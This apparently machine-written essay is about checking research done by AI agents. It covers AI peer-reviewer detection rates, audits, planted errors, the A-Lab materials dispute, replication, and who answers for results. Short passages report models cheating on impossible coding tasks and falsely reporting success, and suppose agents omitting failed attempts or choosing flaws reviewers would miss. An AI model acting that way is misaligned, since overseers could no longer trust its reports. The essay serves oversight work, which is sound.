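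*The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) argues that companies shouldn't treat verification as a junior task and should assign their scarce experts to the outputs where errors would do the most harm. It is an opinion piece without data, but its advice fits the table. The most experienced people should do the five full reviews, even though a manager may be tempted to have them clear the easy reports quickly.

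### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer could read all 12 reports every day, but recent tests give fairly clear evidence against letting it decide which ones people can skip. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The most that any reviewer found was 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The best reviewer in astrophysics was the group's own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with tools that check algebra and numbers and look up the cited papers.

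The share of astrophysics errors found depended heavily on the model and the prompt. With the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models found 12%, 37% and 60% of the errors. Claude Code, a coding agent, went from 29% with a short prompt to 61% with detailed instructions. It could run scripts in both cases, but it wrote none with the short prompt. If a team only asks a good model to "review this report", the model may find less than half of the errors it could find with better instructions.

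*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI review systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors. This suggests that an alignment team gains little from running one reviewer three times but can gain a lot from adding reviewers built on different models.

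All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no reviewer asked about it. This gap is serious because leaving out failed attempts is one of the most common ways to make a result look better than it is. Requiring agents to list their abandoned attempts helps somewhat, but an agent could leave some out, so a script should compare the list with the logs.

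These detection rates are also mostly for clear-cut errors, such as a wrong sign or two numbers that disagree. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and weak experiments because they are hard to score. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with one altered finding, result or conclusion each, and the best reviewer caught the alteration in only 27% of them. It used smaller models than the other two studies, so the figure probably understates what current systems can do. Still, the invented team's reviewers spend their time checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

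False alarms are a smaller problem, but someone has to read them. For most reviewers in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, fewer than 10% of complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right.

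AI reviewers do much better when they can see how the work was done. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) looked for hidden faults in AI-run research, such as test data leaking into training or reporting only the best of many results. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), automated audits in that study were right 54% of the time with only the finished paper, barely better than a coin toss, and 82% of the time with the code and logs.

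In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) recorded every step their research agents took. An auditing agent that could search this record scored 96.5% on a measure that combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its reported errors that were correct. In a small study, scientists who worked with such an agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed by hand. The group was testing its own system, and an altered claim that contradicts the log is probably among the easiest errors to find with the log at hand. Still, the results agree in direction with the others, and giving the reviewer the logs takes very little effort.

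People and AI reviewers also seem to notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that the two groups mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked scientists to judge reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in the code, though one thought they did better than the human reviewers only in this respect.

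Suppose 20 of every 100 reports have a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer catches 70% of the flawed ones with no false alarms. If the team let it approve reports alone, it would pass 86 reports, of which 6, or 7%, would be flawed. That is much lower than 20%, but still too high for results that other work will build on. A sensible rule is that the reviewer's complaint can move a report from a quick look to a full review, but its approval can't move a report from a full review to a quick look.

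### Random audits

Some flawed reports will pass however the team sorts them. The team can estimate how many by picking passed reports at random and having someone read them again very carefully, without knowing what the first reviewer thought.

If a share p of the passed reports is flawed, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − p)^n. With p at 5% and n at 59, that chance is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So if the auditor reads 59 random reports and finds no serious flaw, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of passed reports are flawed. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are flawed, the auditor needs to read 299 and find no serious flaw. When no flaws are found, the upper limit on the flawed share is roughly 3 divided by the number of reports read.

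Gao and colleagues did an audit like this during their trial. Two senior technologists reread 151 of the 4,540 thyroid results that the software had passed and found none that they would have held. This is good evidence, but by the same calculation, up to about 2% of the passed results, or about 90 patients' results, could have been wrong.

Allowing for one flawed report makes the required sample considerably larger. A team that wants to show a flaw rate below 5% then has to plan on reading 93 reports. It also has to fix the number beforehand, because an auditor who is free to keep reading will eventually reach a point where the figures look acceptable.

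At one audit a day, 59 reports take about three months and 299 take more than a year. By then the team will probably have switched to a new model, so the early audits will describe an agent it no longer uses. For most teams, a limit of 5% is therefore realistic, but a limit of 1% is realistic only for very common routine reports.

The auditor misses flaws too. If she notices only 70% of flawed reports, 59 clean audits show that fewer than 5% of reports have flaws she would notice, so the upper limit for all flawed reports is about 7%. Chan and colleagues point out that flaws in scientific papers may surface only long after publication. When a flaw surfaces months after a report passed, the team should count it as a miss.

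Audits estimate the share of passed reports that are flawed. The missed-error rate is the share of flawed reports that pass, so it also depends on how many flawed reports the reviewers stopped. Suppose reviewers pass 200 reports and stop 12 flawed ones, and audits indicate that about 4% of the passed reports, or 8, are flawed. The reviewers then missed about 8 of 20 flawed reports, or 40%, but a manager who saw only the 4% might think they were missing few.

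### Planted errors

A more direct way to measure the missed-error rate is to put known errors into the work that reviewers check and count how many they find. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, tested its whole organization in a similar way. A few people were allowed to secretly insert fake signals into the detectors. In September 2010 the instruments recorded what looked like a collision between two dense objects, such as black holes or neutron stars. Hundreds of scientists spent about six months analyzing it and prepared a paper. In March 2011 their leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake. The exercise showed that the scientists could recognize and assess such a signal, but it also gave everyone a reason to suspect that the next one might be fake. It took a great deal of skilled labor, more than most research teams could spare.

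Quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center prepare mock cases and send them through the same channels as real evidence. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests. The disguise matters because people who know they are being tested tend to take more care than usual.

The invented team could copy a sound report and introduce a flaw of a kind it has found before. One person would keep the list of planted reports, and software would prevent anyone from using them for a decision. The planted flaws should include deletions as well as wrong statements. The AI reviewers found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to start removing key sentences to make the test informative. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant. This grading is worth copying because a reviewer who finds every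 blatant error may still miss most of the subtle ones.

If reviewers find 21 of 30 planted flaws, their missed-error rate is about 30%. If they also found 35 real flaws in the same period, there were probably about 50 in all, and they missed 15. But with only 30 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be between 51% and 85%, so they could have missed as few as 6 real flaws or as many as 34. A team should collect several months of results from planted flaws before it uses them to compare two ways of reviewing, and it shouldn't use them to rank individual reviewers.

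The larger uncertainty is whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Litvak admits that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. An agent trying to mislead its reviewers would presumably choose a flaw the team hadn't thought to plant.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

The third method needs no plants. Two people review the same set of reports separately and compare their lists. Say Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12, so he seems to find about half of all errors. If his 10 are half, there are about 20:

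total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 are still in the reports. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some, release them and count the marked ones in the next catch. With such small numbers, the total could easily be anywhere from 16 to 25.

The calculation assumes that Ben is as likely to find an error Ana missed as one she found. Usually he is less likely to, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. The lists then overlap more than the formula assumes, and the estimate comes out too low. If the reports also contained ten omissions that neither person would ever notice, the lists would be the same and the formula would still give 20.

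The results of Zubeldia and colleagues show how large this effect can be, because the number of planted errors is known. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 of 177 errors and Claude Code found 108. Their detections were only weakly correlated, at 0.27, which implies that both systems found about 87 of the same errors. The formula gives a total of 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155 errors. The two systems had found 146 between them, so a team would conclude that the systems had missed about 9 errors, when they had missed 31.

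On numerical errors alone, the two systems' detections were almost unrelated, and the formula gives about 45, the true number. So the method can work well if the reviewers really are different. Two copies of one model are the worst choice, and two people from the same group who trained together aren't ideal. A person and an AI reviewer may be a better pair, provided both look for the same kinds of error. If one checks only the code and the other only the argument, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

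The method takes little extra work when a team already has two people read its most important reports. Its estimate works best as a minimum, so a team that gets an estimate of 4 remaining errors should assume there are at least 4.

### Signs that review has stopped working

All three measurements take weeks, and a review process can decay faster than that. Some warning signs are visible in the team's ordinary records.

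Falling review times are the easiest warning sign to see. They may be harmless, perhaps because the agents have started to prepare better reports. To find out, the team can check how many planted errors reviewers caught in the same weeks. If reviewers take half as long and still find 70% of the planted errors, they have become more efficient. A long, novel report that takes no longer to review than a short, familiar one is also suspicious. Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation warns that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed tend to rubber-stamp, so a manager who praises short queues may be causing the problem. Reviewers can also come to trust the agents too much after a long run of good reports.

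An approval rate near 100% can mean that reviewers are missing serious flaws. Suppose audits and planted flaws suggest that 10% of incoming reports are seriously flawed. Reviewers who approve 98% of reports reject only 2 in every 100, so they approve at least 8 of the 10 flawed ones. The same approval rate would be fine if only 1% of reports were flawed, so the team needs its own estimate of how often the agents go wrong.

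Audits can also fail. An auditor with a busy week will be tempted to take most of her sample from the reports released by rule, because they are short and alike. If she does, the team will conclude from 59 sound routine runs that fewer than 5% of its reports are flawed, although nobody has rechecked the five difficult reports a day on which its decisions depend. Software should draw a separate sample from each group in the sorting table, and the team should record every report that an auditor skips or replaces.

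## Having others repeat and challenge important results

A reviewer can read a report closely and still accept its author's idea of what the experiment measured. Before a team relies on an important result, someone else should therefore repeat the work or try to show that the result means something different. Chemists learned this from a self-driving laboratory in California, whose robots made dozens of compounds in 17 days, but it took more than two years to settle what those compounds were.

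### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) describes its first long run. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and the temperature. Robot arms then weighed, mixed and heated the powders, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray instrument. If less than half of the product was the intended compound, an algorithm proposed another recipe. The laboratory tried 355 recipes for 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable, and the group reported making 41 "novel" ones, a success rate of 71%.

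The software identified each product from how it scattered X-rays. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a powder produces a pattern of peaks a little like a fingerprint. The group had no measured patterns for its targets, so the software calculated them from the predicted structures. A machine-learning model compared the calculated patterns with the measured one and identified the compounds that were probably in the powder. A second program then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which meant calculating the pattern those compounds would produce together and adjusting details such as the spacing of the atoms until it matched the measured pattern as closely as possible.

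A close match can still be wrong, because different mixtures sometimes produce almost the same pattern. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that the standard fit score can mislead in both directions, so expert crystallographers look at the plotted curves before they accept a refinement. *Rongzai agent* (2026) reports that a newer system, an AI agent, got better fit scores than human specialists on three of five samples, for example 2.88% against 4.42%, where lower is better. The agent is evidently good at fitting curves, but the scores alone don't show that it understood the samples better.

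### What other chemists found

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on the social network X. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also sent *Nature* a list of cases in which the calculated pattern looked nothing like the measured one. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, offered to work with him on a full analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through 43 products, which included two that people had obtained by regrinding and reheating failed samples. The A-Lab group had classed 36 of these as full successes and 7 as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35 of the 36, often more than one:

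- For 24 compounds, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the product was ordered.
- For 18, the fit was very poor and often missed strong peaks.
- For 8, the structure in the fit differed from the one the group had predicted.
- For 3, the identification was right, but the standard database of crystal structures already listed the compound.

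They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The most common problem is that the software treats the ordered version of a known disordered compound as a new material. In a disordered compound, two elements share the same positions at random, like red and yellow bricks laid in no particular order. In the ordered version, the elements follow a regular pattern, like alternating bricks in a wall of the same shape. Many real compounds are disordered, but the Materials Project, the database from which the A-Lab's targets came, contains only ordered structures because disordered ones are hard to calculate.

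One of the 41 compounds the A-Lab reported making contained tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. Leeman and colleagues calculated that its X-ray diffraction pattern would be almost identical to that of a disordered compound that chemists had described in the 1980s. The A-Lab's measurement fit a mixture of that disordered compound and ordinary tin oxide well.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, so their data were worse than the originals, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. This hardly matters for the tin compound, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that it would be hard to tell whether they were ordered even from a perfect measurement. The A-Lab's software checked whether the pattern was consistent with the target. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also check whether known materials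 would explain the pattern just as well.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab group with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he presented more data in support of the compounds and agreed that a person could do a better refinement. But he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, rather than what people could do outside it. That is a fair description of an engineering project but a weaker defense of a paper with "novel materials" in its title, because readers wanted to know whether the materials were new, regardless of how the laboratory had identified them.

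In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data. They also reanalyzed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. The group confirmed 36 (not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues had examined) and called the other 4 inconclusive. The corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports a success rate of 63%.

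The two analyses disagree less than it appears from their numbers. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of the target as a success if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues counted such a product as an error because chemists already knew the disordered compound. Both groups can be right about the same powder, because one was judging whether the recipe worked and the other whether the product was new. They still seem to differ over some of the poor fits. The evidence supports the claim that the A-Lab is good at making compounds from predicted recipes, but not the claim that it discovered 41 new ones.

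The robots worked well, and Leeman and colleagues call that side of the work impressive. Repeating the syntheses would have produced the same powders and diffraction patterns, and the same misreading of them. The dispute was about what the patterns meant, and resolving it took people who knew disordered oxides well and had looked at many such patterns. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved publication, but that for now a knowledgeable person has to determine what the laboratory made.

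The A-Lab now involves such people routinely. Two experts independently judged each of the 1,351 X-ray scans from the laboratory in the dataset *The Precursor Genome* (2026), and a person redid the refinement where the software had it wrong. The scans went through *Dara* (2025), a program that generates and tests several explanations for a pattern and reportedly matches a human expert. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that the group's newer framework sends ambiguous results to a person.

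da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, see the episode as an example of social media serving as real-time peer review. It worked because the data were public and a specialist happened to look. Most reports by research agents never leave the company, so an alignment team can't count on a stranger with the right expertise. It has to appoint one.

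### How research groups catch errors

Scientists challenged one another's results long before laboratories were automated. For *Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism* (2001), the sociologist Jason Owen-Smith observed and interviewed members of a neuroscience laboratory. He describes their skepticism about one another's findings as a way to evaluate and control the work, as well as a scientific ideal. Colleagues questioned a result while its author could still repeat the experiment. Because this is a close study of one laboratory, it can't show how many errors the questioning caught.

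The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the weekly meetings of four molecular biology laboratories for *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995). Two of the groups had a similar problem with proteins sticking to a filter. The group with varied backgrounds found a solution in the meeting by comparing the problem with others they had seen, while the group made up entirely of experts on the same bacterium took much longer. This is only one comparison, but it fits the A-Lab case, in which the useful critics came from outside the group.

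In a later analysis of such laboratories, *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues counted 417 results, of which a little over half were unexpected. The laboratories' scientists at first blamed the method for almost nine in ten of the unexpected results. That is sensible because methods often fail, but a result that matches the prediction doesn't prompt the same search for faults, so a team has to arrange that search on purpose. Each weekly meeting could cover one welcome result, with somebody from another project assigned to look for other explanations.

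Having a second person work on an analysis doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. For *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* (2014), Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues asked the researchers behind 697 psychology articles whether more than one author had worked on the statistics, and got answers for about half of the articles. They also used software to test whether the reported figures agreed with one another. In 63% of the articles, at least one p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) didn't match the figures beside it. In 20%, a mismatch might have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. These errors were no less common in articles where more than one author had worked on the statistics.

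The authors may have called in a second analyst mainly for difficult work, which would hide some of the benefit of having one. More likely, people who share an analysis don't necessarily recalculate each other's numbers. Software found these errors in seconds, so a team should leave such comparisons to a script and give the second analyst work that a script can't do.

In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*, Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results and looked for errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and the rest gave minimal guidance to an AI that did the work. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results at about the same rate, and the human-only teams' rate was 57 percentage points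 higher than the AI-led teams'. The human-only teams found an average of 0.7 more major errors per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams.

The teams used ChatGPT in 2024, so the poor results of the AI-led teams are out of date. Kirgis and colleagues showed that agents have since done all the engineering for two research papers without help. The result for AI-assisted teams may be less dated. People with an assistant reproduced the numbers as often as people without one but noticed fewer serious problems, perhaps because they spent their time on the assistant or trusted it too much. A more capable assistant could make that worse. A person asked to challenge an important result should probably write down their own doubts before seeing an AI reviewer's list.

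### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

All of these studies concern human errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder for reviewers to notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

One reason to have others repeat and challenge important results is that training agents on reviewers' verdicts can teach them to avoid obvious errors but not subtle ones. Suppose 100 reports contain 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 11 and miss 9. After the developer trains the agents on these verdicts, the next 100 reports contain 2 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. At the same detection rates, reviewers catch about 4 and miss about 8. They now find almost two thirds fewer errors, but nearly as many get through, and the share of errors they miss has risen from 45% to 68%.

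Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to check file names. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice, so a test can also reveal its purpose through details that no reviewer would check.

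The volume of work adds to the problem, since more reports contain more errors and leave less time to check each one. Some future arguments may also be impossible for people to understand, for instance because they depend on concepts that no person has learned. This last reason is the most speculative, but if it is right, more careful reading won't help, and the team will have to rely on tests of what the arguments predict.

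Many of today's errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. A reviewer who runs the code will usually notice these problems. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about tasks where reviewers have no code or test to run.

Agents are much easier to experiment on than people, and they leave detailed logs, which Chan and colleagues see as an aid to oversight. Human researchers can't forget a result and start over, and few would agree to repeat a month's work five times. With an agent, a team can give the same question to a fresh copy that has never seen the original result and check whether it reaches the same answer. The team can also change one instruction and rerun the whole study overnight.

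These advantages help mainly with errors that are recorded. An auditor can find an abandoned run in a log, but not an assumption that the agent never considered, because the log has no entry for it. A fresh copy of the same model will probably make the same assumption. The A-Lab's data were in the published paper, and they became useful when somebody examined them with a different idea of what they might show.

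### What a second checker adds

The invented team can estimate how much a checker with a different point of view helps. If 20 reports are flawed and the first checker catches 60% of them, 8 remain. A second checker who also catches 60%, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, catches about 5 of those 8 and leaves about 3. A second checker with exactly the same blind spots catches the same 12 as the first and leaves all 8.

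Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m of the flawed reports, and r is the correlation between their misses, the expected number that both miss is

flawed reports × [m² + r × m × (1 − m)]

If there are 20 flawed reports and each of two checkers misses 40% of them (m = 0.4), an average of 3.2 go undetected when the checkers' misses are uncorrelated and 8 when the correlation is 1. At 0.27, the correlation Zubeldia and colleagues found between two AI reviewers, about 4.5 would go undetected. At 0.5, the number would be 5.6, the same as if the second checker caught only 30% of errors but was independent of the first. So a fairly weak checker with a different background can be as useful as a strong one who thinks like the first.

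Repeated checks can seem independent even when they share a source of error. The A-Lab's software estimated confidence in a compound by running 100 versions of one neural network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and counting how many gave the same answer. This is a reasonable way to detect a blurry pattern, but all 100 versions were trained on the same simulated patterns, so a mistake in those patterns would have caused the same error in all of them. The refinement program wasn't a fully separate check either, because it started from the compounds that the network had identified.

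Tools from different makers can make the same mistakes too. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, describes how prediction tools still mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. In one of his examples, Microsoft's MatterGen predicted a new ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but when chemists made it, the product was disordered. Microsoft had no part in the A-Lab, but both projects faced the difficulty that ordered structures are easier to calculate than disordered ones. Similarly, an alignment team that adds a reviewer from another AI company removes one shared cause of error but may keep several others, such as similar training data or the same popular benchmark.

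The team can use the planted errors it already has to measure how independent a second checker would be from the first. It collects the reports whose planted flaws the first checker missed, mixes them with sound ones and gives them to a candidate second checker. If she normally finds 60% of planted flaws and also finds about 60% of these, the two checkers are close to independent. If she finds only 10% of these, she adds little. Nine or ten missed flaws are too few for a firm answer, so the team should pool results from several months. It should also keep the first checker's comments from her until she has finished, because she is likely to look somewhere else once she knows that a colleague found the code sound.

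### Three ways to repeat a result

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model much less sycophantic. The team can rerun the agent's code, have someone rewrite the experiment from its written description, or test the claim in another way. Each successive check reuses less of the original work, so it can expose errors that the previous one would reproduce.

| Repetition | What stays the same | An error it can expose | An error it would repeat |
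|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Code, data and test | The score came from one lucky training run | The scoring script counts a blank answer as a polite disagreement |
| Rewrite from the description | The described method and the test questions | The fault in the scoring script | The model has learned to recognize this style of question |
| Test the claim another way | Only the claim | The model still flatters users in ordinary conversation | Both tests rest on the same mistaken idea of sycophancy |

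**Rerunning the code** should start from a clean copy, on a machine the agent hasn't used, with a new random seed. A script can do it overnight, and a person needs to look only if the result changes. This takes little enough effort to do for any result that someone else will use. But a successful rerun is weak evidence that the result is correct, because a bug in the code will usually cause the same error again.

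**Rewriting the experiment** requires a second agent, preferably built on a different model, that works from the method description without seeing the code. If the description is too vague to work from, the team has already learned that it needs more detail. Even if the rewrite works, its score will differ a little from the original's by chance. By the delta-check formula, if repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, two sound versions will differ by more than about 5.5 points only one time in twenty. A larger gap needs an explanation, which may well be a fault in the rewrite, and finding it takes most of the human time.

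**Testing the claim another way** takes the most thought. The original test states a wrong answer, but a new one could show the model the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. Somebody who didn't design the first test should design this one. The A-Lab's four inconclusive compounds need this kind of repetition because X-ray diffraction alone can't settle what they are. Another X-ray scan wouldn't help, and the group itself names electron microscopy and mass spectrometry as techniques to add.

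If the new test disagrees with the old one, the original claim may be too broad rather than false. For example, the method might stop a model from endorsing wrong facts but not from giving undeserved praise. Such a method is still useful, so the team can keep it and narrow the claim.

Before choosing a new test, the team should list other possible explanations for the score. For example, the retrained model may contradict everyone, including users who are right, or it may give such short answers that it rarely agrees with anything. An agent can draft the list quickly, and a person can pick the explanations worth testing. The A-Lab group did much the same in its manual reanalysis, looking for known compounds that would explain each pattern and comparing the fit of any it found with the target's.

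Bowkis and colleagues discuss using debate for arguments that no experiment can settle. Two AI systems argue for and against a claim until they reach one step on which the disagreement depends, and a person judges only that step. This could save reviewers a lot of reading, but some of those steps will be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a small model shows about a large one. Debate also has no good way yet to combine pieces of evidence that share an assumption, which becomes a serious problem when a team judges a whole body of results.

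### When repetition is worth its cost

A repetition is worth its cost c if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the result has a flaw of the relevant kind, d is the chance that the repetition reveals it, and L is the loss if the team relies on the flawed result. Suppose one report in ten has a serious coding fault, a rewrite reveals 60% of such faults, and it takes half a day of a person's time. It then pays whenever a mistake would waste more than about 8 working days. Suppose also that one result in five depends on a misleading test, that a different test would reveal this half the time, and that designing and running one takes 5 days. That pays when a mistake would waste more than 50 days.

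If two colleagues plan to spend a month building on an experiment, about 40 working days are at stake, so by this estimate the team should have an agent rewrite the experiment but can skip the new test. If the training method will go into every later model, the team should do both the rewrite and the new test. These probabilities are guesses, but after a few months the team can replace them with its own record of what each kind of repetition found. For a faster answer, it could have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, as Bowkis and colleagues propose, and see which errors are caught by a rerun and which by a rewrite.

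The formula doesn't help when a result could determine whether a model is released. In most sciences, a wrong result wastes some effort until later work exposes it. Here, the error might surface only after the release, and nobody can express the resulting loss in working days. Such a result should go through all three kinds of repetition, and at least one person who had no part in the research should try to refute it.

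The hypothetical team has time for these checks if it is selective. Its five reviewers have five person-days available each working day. At half a day per full review, the sorting scheme described earlier takes about three of those person-days. Reruns need almost no human time, but one rewrite a day and one new test every two weeks would together take another person-day, leaving one for audits, the backlog and unexpected work.

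The team should also decide in advance how to treat a result while its repetition is in dispute. Readers of the A-Lab paper waited almost 26 months for *Nature*'s correction. A team that keeps its results in one database can mark a disputed result and everything that depends on it the same day, then remove the mark once somebody finds the reason for the disagreement.

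## Dividing the work and naming who answers for it

When a result is disputed, somebody has to find out why and decide whether people may keep using it. In a human study, this is usually the author. When agents have designed, run and written up the study, the team has to appoint someone, and should do so before the study starts. The team also has to divide the remaining work among its people, and how it divides the work may affect how many errors remain.

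### Divided work and retracted papers

Walsh, Lee and Tang (2018), in *Pathogenic Organization in Science*, compared 262 retracted papers with 494 similar papers that were not retracted. Retractions were more common when a team had divided its work more finely, even after the researchers accounted for team size. In a London School of Economics blog post about the research, Lee and Walsh explained that they measured the division of work by the share of a paper's tasks that exactly one person performed. Suppose a study has five tasks: design, materials, experiments, analysis and writing. If one person did the analysis alone and two people shared each of the other tasks, the share is 20%. If every task had a single specialist, the share is 100%, and no second person knew how any of the steps was done.

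Lee and Walsh suggest several reasons for the pattern. Results lose their caveats as they pass from one specialist to the next, so an uncertain measurement can look reliable by the time it reaches the statistician. Each person assumes the others have checked, and colleagues who trust one another hesitate to ask hard questions. The biologist David Baltimore said he couldn't independently judge a collaborator's results in a disputed paper because she supplied expertise he lacked. An appeals panel later cleared her of misconduct. Dividing work finely also makes fraud easier. James Hunton, an accounting professor, was his team's sole source of data and gave his co-authors only summaries, citing confidentiality agreements.

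The comparison can't show that dividing the work causes retractions. Teams under pressure may both divide their work more and make more mistakes, and Walsh and colleagues found that high-stakes incentives and a culture of corruption were also associated with more retractions. Journals retract only papers in which somebody has found a problem, often fraud, so retractions are a poor measure of honest error. The researchers also chose about two unretracted papers for every retracted one, so their sample can't show what fraction of finely divided projects go wrong.

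Scientists may be dividing their work more finely. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analyzed 117,211 papers published in PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025. They used CRediT, a standard list of 14 contributor roles such as software, formal analysis and supervision. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, fewer co-authors took part in each activity than expected from the earlier trend, and authors' roles became narrower and overlapped less. The analysis relies on publication dates, not on records of who used AI. *Beyond authorship* (2025) reports that PLOS also adopted new authorship recommendations in May 2023, and these may have changed how authors describe their roles. But the shift appeared mainly in teams whose members had never worked together, and new recommendations would presumably have affected established teams too.

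With research agents, a study can include steps that no person carried out. That could be worse than leaving a step to one specialist, but it could also be better, because anyone on the team can open an agent's logs, while Hunton's co-authors had only his word. Lee and Walsh recommend independent checks, task rotation, cross-training and overlapping responsibilities, though they admit that these may lower a team's output. The invented team could start with overlapping responsibilities, by having whoever reads an agent's code also read the plan behind it and the analysis that uses the code's output.

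### Three ways to assign responsibility

The director of a US clinical laboratory is legally responsible for everything it reports. Under *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, a federal rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations, directors may delegate duties to qualified staff but remain responsible for making sure those duties are performed properly. No one may direct more than five laboratories. The director must also state in writing what each employee may do and which results need a supervisor's review before the laboratory reports them.

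This arrangement works easily with automation, since the director answers for a result whether a technologist or software released it. No director reads thousands of results a day, but she can tell whether the method works from control samples, staff records and test samples sent by an outside program. This is enough for potassium tests, because a method that worked on yesterday's samples will very probably work on today's. A new alignment study has no such track record. This kind of responsibility therefore suits the invented team's routine runs, where one person can answer for the sycophancy test and its release rules, but it doesn't suit the other nine reports a day.

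Scientific journals attach responsibility to authorship. Many use the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require every author to have contributed substantially and to accept accountability for the work. The CRediT taxonomy records who did what in more detail, but it doesn't establish who answers for the whole, and it has no role for a machine. Records of contributions are also often missing when people need them. Of 786 retracted medical articles examined in *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, only 38% included a statement of who had contributed what.

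Most journals prohibit listing an AI system as an author, and Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, think this should continue. They compare an agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent answers for it because the parent had a duty to supervise. They think scientists who use agents likewise have a duty to oversee them, disclose what the agents did, and answer questions about the research afterward.

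One objection is that if an agent does nearly everything, no human has contributed enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should then contribute more, ideally from the beginning. They concede that auditing the data or reproducing an experiment at the end is possible but not as good. They also acknowledge that some philosophers would grant current AI systems a degree of moral agency. A research team doesn't need to settle that question, because it needs a responsible person either way. The developer may have withdrawn the model by the time somebody finds its error, and a colleague with an urgent question needs someone who is still available to answer it.

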